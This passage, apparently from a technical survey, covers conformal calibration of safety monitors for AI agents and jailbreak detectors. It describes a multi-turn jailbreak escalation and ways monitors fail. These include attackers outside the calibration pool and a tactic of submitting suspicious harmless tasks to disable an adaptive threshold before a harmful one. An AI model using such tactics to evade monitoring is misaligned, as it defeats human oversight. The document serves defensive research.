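These minimums are enough for a guarantee but not necessarily for a good monitor. With 59 trajectories, the threshold is the highest score among the safe tasks, and the false-alarm rate averages 1.7%, well below the 5% allowed. With 99, the developer can use the second-highest score and still have 96% confidence, and the false-alarm rate averages 2%. The average gets closer to 5% as the calibration set grows.

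The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it requires independent trajectories. Suppose the 59 tasks come from six users, and all tasks from one user have nearly the same highest score. The chance that no score exceeds $c$ is then about $0.95^6$, or 74%, although the developer believes it is below 5%. Exchangeability alone limits the average rate to 1 in 60, but up to a third of calibration sets could still have a rate above 5%.

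High confidence about the calibration set also doesn't protect against new kinds of data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) used thresholds with 90% confidence to decide which of a model's answers to release. The thresholds missed their targets in 14 of 16 transfers to datasets where the model's error rate was above the target.

### Conf-Guard's guarantee about missed attacks

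Conf-Guard, the monitor by Zhang and colleagues that limits missed attacks instead of false alarms, also calibrates on whole trajectories. It looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving harmful answers. Many now take several turns and begin with harmless questions. In one of the paper's examples, the user first asks about famous sports rivalries, then about unorthodox ways to unsettle opponents, and by the sixth turn wants to frame an athlete with fake video.

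The monitor computes a score $s(z,t)$ from the conversation $z$ up to turn $t$, before the user sees the model's reply. Low scores are suspicious, and the monitor ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold $\lambda$ or below. The last turn whose reply the user sees is then

$$\tau(z,\lambda) = \min\bigl(\inf\{t : s(z,t) \le \lambda\} - 1,\ |z|\bigr),$$

where $|z|$ is the number of turns. The 1 is subtracted because the monitor withholds the reply that triggered it. The outer minimum covers conversations that the monitor never stops.

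Each malicious conversation in the calibration set comes with a label $\tau^*$, the last turn before the first harmful reply, or the last turn of all if the model never gave one. The monitor acts in time if $\tau(z,\lambda) \le \tau^*$. To stop a share $\gamma$ of attacks in time, Conf-Guard uses the lowest threshold that stops enough of the calibration attacks:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\tau(Z_i,\lambda) \le \tau_i^*\} \ge (n+1)\gamma\right\}.$$

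With 99 attacks and $\gamma = 95\%$, it has to stop at least 95 of them. The theorem states that if the labelled conversations, including the new one, are exchangeable, and the score was chosen independently of them, then

$$P\bigl(\tau(Z_{n+1},\hat\lambda) \le \tau_{n+1}^*\bigr) \ge \gamma.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this from conformal risk control, which requires that raising $\lambda$ never turn a success into a failure. This holds because raising $\lambda$ can only stop a conversation earlier. The ranking argument works here too, using only each attack's lowest score up to and including the first harmful reply.

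The guarantee applies only to attacks, which makes it much stronger than one about all traffic. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that does nothing gets 99.9% of conversations right. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor could satisfy it by ending every conversation before the first reply.

To avoid stopping innocent users, Zhang and colleagues combine two scores. One is the output of an existing jailbreak classifier, and the other is the distance between a turn and the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations, computed from numerical representations of the text. They either add the scores or run two separate monitors, and with two monitors they stop either when one would stop or only when both would. The first rule keeps the guarantee without correction, because adding a monitor can only stop attacks earlier. The second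 requires halving the misses permitted for each monitor.

In the tests, one language model attacked another over several turns, using 13 known strategies on ten topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in one dataset, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5 in another. A third dataset combined prompts from human attackers with harmless conversations from WildChat. The models themselves labelled the turns as harmful or not. Human annotators checked a tenth of the attacks from some of the datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels. Across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, Zhang and colleagues found no violation of the guarantee beyond what chance could explain.

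The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor ended, varied greatly. The table shows results for the WildGuard classifier combined with the distance score, when the model under attack had instructions to comply with harmful requests.

| False-alarm rate per conversation | Human attacks that succeeded | Gemini attacks that succeeded | GPT attacks that succeeded |
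|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 23% | 6% |
| 5% | 47% | 13% | 3% |
| 10% | 36% | 11% | 3% |
| 15% | 19% | 10% | 1% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corresponding guarantee was to stop 97% of the GPT attacks but only about 45% of the human ones. The human dataset had only 89 test attacks, so its figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points. Human attackers may be harder to detect, but the harmless conversations also differed between datasets. WildChat contains messages from real users, while a language model wrote the harmless questions in the other two datasets, which may make them unusually easy to recognise as harmless.

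The results also show why a developer can't always have both guarantees. If the score doesn't separate attacks from innocent users well enough, any threshold sensitive enough to stop 95% of attacks will also stop more than 5% of innocent users.

Conf-Guard's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, even when they contain only 15 attacks. But when Zhang and colleagues drew small calibration sets 200 times, the share of attacks stopped varied widely between sets. The spread narrowed quickly as the sets grew, and a single set of 60 attacks gave nearly the same results as the full set of 416.

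### Attackers from outside the pool

Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it applies to whole conversations and not to the turns within them. If a company picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool for each conversation, the conversations are exchangeable even when the attackers do their best and adapt from turn to turn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could approximate this by hiring randomly chosen teams of professional testers (red-teamers).

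This is right about the calibration conversations, but the theorem also requires the next attack to come from the same draw. Real attackers select themselves instead of being drawn from a company's list of red-teamers, and they may use methods invented after the company calibrated its monitor. Zhang and colleagues name new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation of their work.

They also tested a mild version of the problem by calibrating on ten of the 13 strategies and testing on the other three, all of which approach the harmful request gradually. The guarantee mostly held but failed in some cases, for instance with the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. This result is somewhat encouraging, but the same language model carried out both the calibration and the test strategies, so the attacks probably had more in common than attacks by two unrelated people would.

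The company would also do better to collect one attack from each of many red teams than many attacks from a few. If it hires five teams and each writes 20 attacks, it has 100 conversations but only five independently drawn teams. An attack by a sixth team is not exchangeable with those 100, even if all six teams come from the same pool.

Attackers can also learn from the monitor. Someone who sees which conversations it ends can change the next attempt, which then depends on the threshold and therefore on the calibration data. Even an attacker who learns nothing has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts if the monitor stops 90% of attacks. A company that wants a guarantee per attacker rather than per conversation would have to treat all of one person's attempts as a single trajectory.

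### Joint coverage in pipelines

Some systems pass each input through a fixed series of models instead of a loop. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) studies a pipeline in which one model finds names in a text, a second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and a third assigns it a type. An error at any stage spoils the result, so the aim is joint coverage, meaning that the prediction set at every stage contains the right answer. PASC takes the highest of the three stages' scores for each calibration text and sets a single cutoff from these maxima. By the same proof as before, joint coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. If no scores are tied, it is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

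With a target of 90%, calibrating each stage separately gave a joint coverage of 86.5%, the Bonferroni correction gave 93.4% and PASC gave 96.4%. Kotte considers PASC's result the best because the sets were equally large on average. But with 1,000 calibration texts and no ties, PASC's coverage should have been almost exactly 90%. Its coverage was also 96.4% when the target was 95%, which suggests that many texts had identical scores. At a target of 80%, PASC reached only 76.6%, while the Bonferroni correction reached 88.7%. The theorem is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence that PASC beats the Bonferroni correction in practice. The evidence against separate calibration is much clearer, because its joint coverage was 53% in a simulation with six stages, about what six independent stages at 90% would give.

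A single cutoff makes sense only if the stages' scores are on comparable scales. If one stage's scores are higher than the others', that stage alone determines the cutoff, just as the last steps did in the drift example.

PASC also needs the raw scores of all stages on the same texts. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) considers pipelines where these scores are not available, for example because the stages come from different vendors. The Bonferroni correction still works, and an audit of how often stages fail together can tighten its bound on the pipeline's failure rate. Li tested this on a pipeline where one model classified network traffic and another identified the type of attack. An audit with access to both stages at once gave a bound 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's, but combining separate certificates for each stage with a bound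 on their overlap gained only 0.6%. A developer who can calibrate the whole pipeline together should therefore do so, as Li also recommends.

### Finding the decisive error

After a task fails, a developer may want to know where it went wrong. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for locating the decisive error, the earliest one from which the agents could not recover. The method returns a run of consecutive steps that contains this error with a chosen probability. A person can read consecutive steps more easily than scattered ones, and software can restart the task from the first step in the run.

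The calibration set consists of failed trajectories with the decisive step labelled. In one version of the method, right filtration, a language model gives each step a suspicion score, and the method keeps a running total from the start, divided by the length of the trajectory. Suppose the first three of five steps score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The running totals are then 0.02, 0.16 and 0.18. If step 2 was the decisive error, the trajectory's calibration score is 0.16. The method sets the threshold from these calibration scores by the usual rule. For a new failed task, it keeps steps from the start while the running total stays within the threshold. Left filtration does the same from the end, and two-way filtration keeps the steps that both versions keep.

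Feng and colleagues tested the method on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. At 80% coverage, right filtration ruled out about 31% of the steps. On simulated mathematics tasks with mostly early errors, it ruled out 64% to 71%, even though the model that scored the steps was no better than chance at finding the error. It did not do clearly better with a fine-tuned model that found the error 73% of the time, ruling out 63% to 65%. Most of the precision therefore seems to come from errors tending to be early in these tasks. Ordinary conformal prediction, which may return scattered steps, ruled out 21% to 24% of the steps with the first model and 78% to 82% with the fine-tuned one.

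Feng and colleagues also let the agents retry from the first step of the stretch that left filtration predicted. The agents then solved between 68% and 77% of the tasks they had failed. Restarting from the single most suspicious step gave 67% to 76%, a difference within the margin of error. On tasks with mostly early errors, left filtration sent the agents back over 90% of their steps.

The method assumes that each failed task has one decisive error, though small mistakes can also add up to a failure. Because it calibrates only on failed tasks, a developer can't use it to determine whether a task has failed.

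## Guarantees when the tasks themselves change

Calibrating on whole tasks allows the steps within a task to depend on each other in any way, but the next task must still be exchangeable with the calibration tasks. This assumption fails when users start giving an agent different work. Suppose 90% of safe tasks at calibration time are short and 10% are long, and the threshold flags 2% of the short ones and 32% of the long ones, or 5% overall. If long tasks later make up half of safe tasks, the monitor will flag 17% of safe tasks, even though neither kind of task has changed.

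Several methods keep some guarantee when the data change. They differ mainly in what the developer has to know: how the new tasks differ from the old ones, how fast the tasks are changing, or whether each past decision was right.

### Weighting tasks by a known shift

A developer who knew the new mix of tasks could give the long calibration tasks more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For a monitor, the input $x$ might be the user's request. The mix of requests may change, but a given request must still lead to the same kinds of trajectories, with the same scores, as before.

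Let $p(x)$ be the old density of requests, $q(x)$ the new one and $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ their ratio. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the $n$ calibration scores, and the unknown new score, an equal weight of $1/(n+1)$. For a new request $x$, the weighted version gives calibration task $i$ the weight

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new task gets the same fraction with $w(x)$ on top. The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to $1-\alpha$. If the new task's own weight is more than $\alpha$, they never do, and the monitor can't raise an alarm.

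Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method in their textbook with two groups whose frequencies change, which here could be short and long tasks. Short tasks go from 90% to 50% of the total, a ratio of 0.56, and long tasks go from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. If the 99 calibration tasks are 90 short and 9 long, their ratios add up to 50 + 45 = 95. A new long task adds 5, so it has exactly 5% of the total weight, and its threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. If long tasks instead grew to 60% of the total, a new one would have 6% of the weight. The monitor could then never flag a long task, because nine long examples are too few to support a 5% guarantee under so large a shift.

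A common rule of thumb for how much data remains after weighting is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is $n$. In the 50% example it is $95^2 / (90 \times 0.56^2 + 9 \times 5^2)$, or about 36, so the threshold from the 99 weighted tasks is about as variable as one from 36 unweighted tasks.

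Developers rarely know the ratio $w(x)$. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input the probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, the estimated ratio is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, up to a constant that cancels. This takes many new inputs, but nobody has to judge whether the new tasks were safe.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. When the inputs were shifted, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% on average. Weighting the calibration data by the true ratio of shifted to original input densities raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weights. Ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data varied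 just as much when its calibration set was cut to the effective sample size of the weighted data.

Those inputs had five variables, and a plain-language request is far more complex. A good classifier might separate old requests from new ones almost perfectly, and then nearly all the estimated ratios would be close to zero or enormous. Even in the wing data, one classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 100% that an input was new, which makes the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99%. Density ratio estimates have also failed when researchers tried them on safety classifiers.

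Even perfect estimates wouldn't help with every shift. If users bring a kind of task that never occurred during calibration, the calibration data contain no examples of it to weight more heavily. Weighting also doesn't help if the same requests begin to produce different scores, as in Hu and Su's experiment with misleading messages.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and large ratios make it harder to be confident about a single set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. That seems far too pessimistic, because these ratios imply that the region holds only about 1% of the new data, and the effective sample size falls by roughly a sixth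 under the formula above.

A developer who can't predict which shift will happen may still be able to list the possible ones. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes a guarantee that holds for every reweighting of the prompts within a chosen class, but not for shifts outside it. The developer might choose a class that includes every change in the mix of a few named topics, for example.

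### Shifts that an agent causes

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new inputs don't depend on the calibration data. Software that learns from past results and then chooses what to do next breaks this assumption. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) showed that weights exist for this case too, and in principle for any data with a joint density $f$.

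Imagine the $n+1$ tasks written on cards, with the cards then dropped on the floor. The developer can read every card but no longer knows which task came last. For each possible order, $f$ gives the probability density of the tasks having occurred in that order. The weight of card $i$ is the probability that it came last:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z_i \mid \text{the cards}) = \frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+1)=i} f(z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, z_{\sigma(n+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, z_{\sigma(n+1)})}.$$

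The denominator sums over all orders $\sigma$, and the numerator sums over only the orders that put card $i$ last. If the data are exchangeable, all orders are equally likely and every weight is $1/(n+1)$. Under covariate shift, the formula reduces to Tibshirani and colleagues' weights. Conformal prediction therefore does not require exchangeability, but exchangeability makes the weights easy to compute. Without such a simplification, the developer has to know $f$ and sum over every order, and 100 tasks have more than $10^{157}$ orders.

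Prinster and colleagues therefore concentrate on a case where most of $f$ cancels. Each new input may depend on everything that came before, but the outcome for a given input must not. In one simulated task, a program designs proteins and uses the results so far to decide which one to test next. The program computes the probability of each choice, so this part of $f$ is available. The relation between proteins and results is unknown, but it cancels because it is the same in every order. The general method, described in slides for a conference talk, is to list the assumptions about $f$, split it into factors that change with the order and factors that don't, and compute the weights from those that change. To save computation, the researchers tried versions that account for one to four steps of feedback. Their methods maintained coverage in protein design and in active learning, where a model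 selects the examples to be labelled. Existing methods lost coverage in both.

A language model agent fits this scheme only in part. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a developer with access to those probabilities could calculate how likely the agent was to take a given action. But nobody can calculate the probability of a user's next request or of a web page's contents. Selecting logged tasks for human review seems to fit the scheme better. If software picks the tasks at random and records each task's probability of being picked, the developer can weight the reviewed tasks to correct for the selection.

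### Limiting the damage from an unknown shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't try to undo the shift. The developer chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration task in advance, typically with higher weights for recent tasks, and the new task has weight 1. After dividing by the total, the weights are $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1 + \sum_j w_j)$, and the threshold is the weighted quantile as before. For a monitor, their theorem becomes

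$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of tasks, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new task and calibration task $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. If the tasks are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is zero and the limit is $\alpha$ again. If the tasks are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped tasks.

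A stronger version of the theorem computes these distances from the tasks' scores instead of the tasks themselves. For example, users might switch from one programming language to another, which changes the tasks a great deal. The switch does not weaken the guarantee if the monitor's scores have the same distribution for both languages.

Suppose the tasks are independent and drift slowly, so that the distance between the new task and the one $k$ tasks earlier is at most $\epsilon k$. If the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ for each step into the past, the extra false-alarm rate is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%. With equal weights on 1,000 calibration tasks, it would rise to 15%. A smaller $\rho$ tightens the bound but reduces the effective amount of calibration data. For a 5% target, $\rho$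 has to stay above 0.95, because otherwise the new task has more than 5% of the weight.

The second case is a sudden change, such as the release of a new tool. If the change happened $k$ tasks ago, the extra rate is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.99$, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 tasks and 5 points after 300. A developer who noticed the change would do better to discard the old tasks and recalibrate on the first 99 safe new ones.

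Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage and the weighted version 89.0%. When they shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 89.9%, which confirms that its earlier shortfall came from changes over time.

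If nothing has changed, fixed weights leave the guarantee intact and only make the threshold less precise, while wrongly estimated density ratios can break it. But the bound for fixed weights contains distances that the developer usually can't measure, so it is more often useful as a reason to favor recent tasks than as a number to rely on. The extra error is also added to the target rate, so for a developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, two more percentage points would mean 21 times as many false alarms as planned. Barber and colleagues point out that if the new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

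Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the bound to the graded losses of conformal risk control. Besides never increasing as the threshold rises, the loss must lie between two limits $A$ and $B$. They choose the lowest threshold at which the weighted calibration loss, plus $B$ times the new task's weight, is at most $\alpha$. The expected loss is then at most

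$$\alpha + (B-A)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

Farinhas and colleagues also suggest how to choose the weights. Minimising the extra term alone would set all calibration weights to zero and leave no usable threshold, so they add a reward for spreading the weight widely. The best weights are then proportional to $\exp(-\beta(B-A)\,d_{TV}(Z,Z^i))$, where a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on similarity. For steady drift, this gives the same exponential decay that Barber and colleagues suggested. For question answering, they give more weight to calibration questions whose numerical representations resemble that of the new question. These weights depend on the data, so the theorem needs a different set of distances, which are no easier to measure.

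### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Instead of modelling the shift, a monitor can react to its own errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$, which they update after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

For a monitor that has to limit false alarms, $t$ counts safe tasks, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if task $t$ set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The step size $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. Suppose the target is 5%, the working level starts there, and the first and third of three safe tasks set off false alarms. The updates are

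$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_2 &= 0.05 + 0.005\,(0.05 - 1) = 0.04525,\\
\alpha_3 &= 0.04525 + 0.005\,(0.05 - 0) = 0.0455,\\
\alpha_4 &= 0.0455 + 0.005\,(0.05 - 1) = 0.04075.
\end{aligned}$$

With 99 calibration scores and the usual rule, the threshold moves from the 95th to the 96th smallest score after the first false alarm and stays there. Each false alarm lowers the working level by 0.00475, and each quiet task raises it by 0.00025, so 19 quiet tasks offset one false alarm, a rate of exactly one false alarm in 20 tasks.

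This bookkeeping is the whole proof. The working level can't go far below 0, because the monitor then raises no alarms and the level climbs back. It can't go far above 1 either, because the monitor then flags everything and the level falls. After $T$ tasks it has moved from its starting point by $\gamma$ times the sum of all the $\alpha - \text{err}_t$, so that sum can't be large. Let $F_T$ be the share of the first $T$ safe tasks that set off a false alarm. If the working level starts at the target, and the target is below 50%, Gibbs and Candès' bound becomes

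$$|F_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1 - \alpha + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

The result makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every task. But with these settings the right-hand side is $191/T$. After 1,000 safe tasks, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24%, and it takes about 19,000 tasks to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step size reduces the number of tasks needed but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

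The method usually does much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices with a target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive level stayed close to the target. They examined 12 shares and chose to show four because the fixed level clearly failed for those, but the adaptive level worked well for all 12.

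Their theory suggests a larger step size when the data shift more, but the user can't know in advance how much they will shift. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds that much of the more detailed theory assumed a fixed reference set of scores, although it is better to use recent scores when the data are shifting.

Errors can also come in clusters even when the long-run average is correct. Suppose an agent's tasks become so routine that 2,000 safe ones in a row score below the threshold, and the developer keeps the original calibration scores. The working level rises from 0.05 to 0.55. If the tasks then become unusual again, the monitor can raise up to 114 false alarms in a row before the rule stops the alarms. The average over the whole period is about 5.4%, close to the target, but that doesn't help the users whose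 114 tasks the monitor stopped. If the same rule controlled missed attacks, the misses could all fall in the week of a serious attack.

### Labels that arrive late or never

The adaptive rule requires feedback soon after each decision on whether the decision was right. This was easy to get for share prices, since the next day's price provided it, and it is also easy to get for many physical systems. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built a monitor for simulated cars that predicts a car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the car might come too close to an obstacle. Five steps later, the real path is known and the monitor can update its threshold.

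The method kept its guaranteed coverage on unfamiliar data, but it wasn't always a good monitor. When Lin, Dutta and colleagues added strong noise to a car's distance sensor, the adaptive method caught 96% of the dangerous situations, compared with 90% for ordinary conformal prediction, but the share of correct alarms fell from 79% to 61%. When they removed five of the sensor's 21 beams, both methods caught only 56% of the dangerous situations. That figure rose to 94% once they also retrained the path predictor on situations it had got wrong. They also tried robust conformal prediction, which assumes a limit on the distance between old and new data, but the actual distance exceeded that limit in every setting.

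An agent that sends a customer list to the wrong address gives no such signal. The company may find out months later, or never. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and someone discovers a harmful one after a month, the agent will have completed 30,000 more under the old threshold.

The problem is much smaller for false alarms than for missed attacks. A person can review every alarm, and the developer can count every task without an alarm as safe, since nearly all of them will be. With these labels, the adaptive rule can control the false-alarm rate per trajectory. However, attackers can exploit the rule to turn the monitor off. With 99 calibration scores and the settings above, nine false alarms in a row push the working level below 1%, where the conformal rule can no longer set a threshold. The monitor then raises no alarms for the next 11 safe tasks. An attacker could submit nine harmless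 tasks that look suspicious and then a harmful one, which the monitor would miss, and the long-run guarantee would still hold.

To control missed attacks, the developer would have to find them among the tasks the monitor did not flag. Suppose one task in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of attacks. Only about one unflagged task in 10,000 is an attack, so reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged tasks at random will most likely find none. Adapting the threshold using only the attacks that are discovered would be worse than not adapting it at all. The monitor caught most of these, so the rule would record almost no errors and relax the threshold as if the monitor were too strict.

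Weighting by density ratios avoids this difficulty because it needs only the new requests, not labels for them. But the developer has to assume that a given request still produces the same scores as before, and checking that takes new labelled tasks. Barber and colleagues' fixed weights fall in between, since they work only if the calibration set contains recent labelled tasks. These are easy to get for safe tasks but hard to get for attacks. Prinster and colleagues point out that weighted methods aim for a guarantee on the next case, while adaptive methods correct errors after the fact, so the guarantees of adaptive methods mean most in the long run.

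### Applications to language models

In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues use density ratios to control how often language models make false statements. Their method re-estimates the ratio as new prompts arrive and reweights the calibration data to match. They prove a bound on the gap between the actual rate of false statements and the target, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration examples grow. CoFact consistently outperformed existing methods in their tests, which included WildChat+, a new dataset of prompts from real users.

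This is a sensible choice when new labels are scarce. But the guarantee holds over the long run, so it offers little assurance for the first days after a sudden change. The method also handles changes in the prompts, but a new version of the model could answer the same prompts differently.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, weight whole agent trajectories. Their system combines the scores of all steps into one score for the trajectory and either accepts the result or intervenes, for instance by asking a person. It aims to limit the share of all runs that are both faulty and accepted. To handle drift, it describes each trajectory by a list of numbers that covers the request, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the answer. Calibration run $i$ then gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d_i/h}$. Here $d_i$ is the distance between that run's numbers and the current run's, and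 $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. These weights reflect similarity and don't estimate a density ratio, so Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. Opoku and Banahene instead assume that similar trajectories carry similar risk. If the average risk changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the risk is at most

$$\alpha + L \cdot W_1(P_t, P_{w,t}).$$

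$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the weighted calibration runs would have to move to match the current ones. The theorem also requires the weighted risk on the calibration data to be below $\alpha$ by a margin of at least $\sqrt{\log(m/\delta)/(2n_{\text{eff}})}$, where $m$ is the number of thresholds considered.

Opoku and Banahene ran experiments in which retrieval and tools became less reliable halfway through. The target risk was 8%. The table shows the risk after the change for three methods: calibrating only on the final answer, calibrating on whole trajectories without weights, and the full method.

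| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole trajectory, no weights | ToolChain-CRC | Runs interrupted by ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85% |
| Retrieval from public text | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58% |
| Running agent loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86% |

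The first two experiments are entirely synthetic. The other three use SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with controlled changes that make retrieval harder. Opoku and Banahene call the last one a live benchmark because a program retrieves passages and calls a counting tool, but none of the experiments calls a language model through an API. The experiments show how the method responds to failures that its designers built in, so they are useful for checking the statistics but provide little evidence about real agents.

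In the first four experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from calibrating on whole trajectories, and the weights added almost nothing. In the last experiment, where the tasks had changed, calibrating on whole trajectories without weights led to nearly three times the allowed risk, but the full method met the target.

The system did so mostly by intervening, and accepted only about 14% of the runs after the change. If the 5.5% is a share of all runs, as the paper's definition implies, then about 40% of the results a user would see as accepted were faulty. A system that stopped every run would have scored 0% on the same measure. Retrieval failed in 91% of the runs after the change, however, so any method would have had trouble.

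The drift theorem probably doesn't cover this result. The effective sample size averaged about 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and $\delta = 5\%$, the required safety margin is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target, so no threshold could satisfy the condition. Satisfying it would require an effective sample size of at least about 600.

The bound also depends on quantities the developer must estimate. Opoku and Banahene estimate $L$ from how much failure rates differed between stretches of the calibration data, and they replace $W_1$ with the distance between the averages of the old and new features. Two sets of runs can have the same average and still be very different, so this substitute can understate the true distance but never overstate it. In a separate check on simulated data, the estimated drift term plus the safety margin came to 0.675, which would raise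 the limit on risk from 8% to about 75%. The measured risk was 0.3%, with interventions in 98% of runs. Opoku and Banahene present the number as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, not as a certificate. It did rise after the change, as it should.

Even as a warning, the drift score works only if the features capture what has gone wrong. If a search tool began returning outdated prices in the usual format, the requests, tool calls and answers could all look normal, and the score would stay low.

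## Ways of combining evidence across steps

Calibrating on whole tasks limits false alarms for any score that a monitor can compute as a task runs. The developer still has to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many step scores into one number. So far, developers have nearly always used the maximum. Another rule calibrated the same way has the same limit on false alarms but can catch quite different unsafe tasks.

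The maximum works well when the harm happens in one step, such as a command that deletes a database, but badly when every step looks harmless. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent starts by searching a database for customer records, which is reasonable. A monitor that checked each action separately would probably approve every one, even if the agent ended up sharing private data.

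### Six rules and two unsafe tasks

Suppose one unsafe eight-step task has a single high score, and another has scores that rise slowly. A third task is safe but has noisy scores. The developer sets each rule's threshold at the highest value among 59 safe tasks, and the noisy task has the highest value under every rule.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
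| Spike (unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow rise (unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy (safe) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The next table shows the value that each rule gives to the three tasks.

| Rule | Noisy safe task (threshold) | Spike | Slow rise | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Spike |
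| Mean of all steps | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Slow rise |
| Moving average, 3 steps | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 | Both |
| Moving average, 5 steps | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.42 | Slow rise |
| Cumulative sum | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Both |
| Noisy-or | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.964 | Both |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 2.93 | 2.44 | Both |

The mean is lower for the spike task than for the safe task, because seven low scores outweigh one high one. The monitor also has to wait until the end of the task to use the mean. If it checked the running mean after every step, the threshold would have to be 0.35 to avoid flagging the safe task, whose running mean reaches that value at step 2, and the monitor would miss both unsafe tasks.

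A moving average uses only the most recent steps, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average over any window exceeds the threshold. A three-step window catches both tasks, though it only narrowly catches the one with the spike. A five-step window dilutes the spike too much to catch it.

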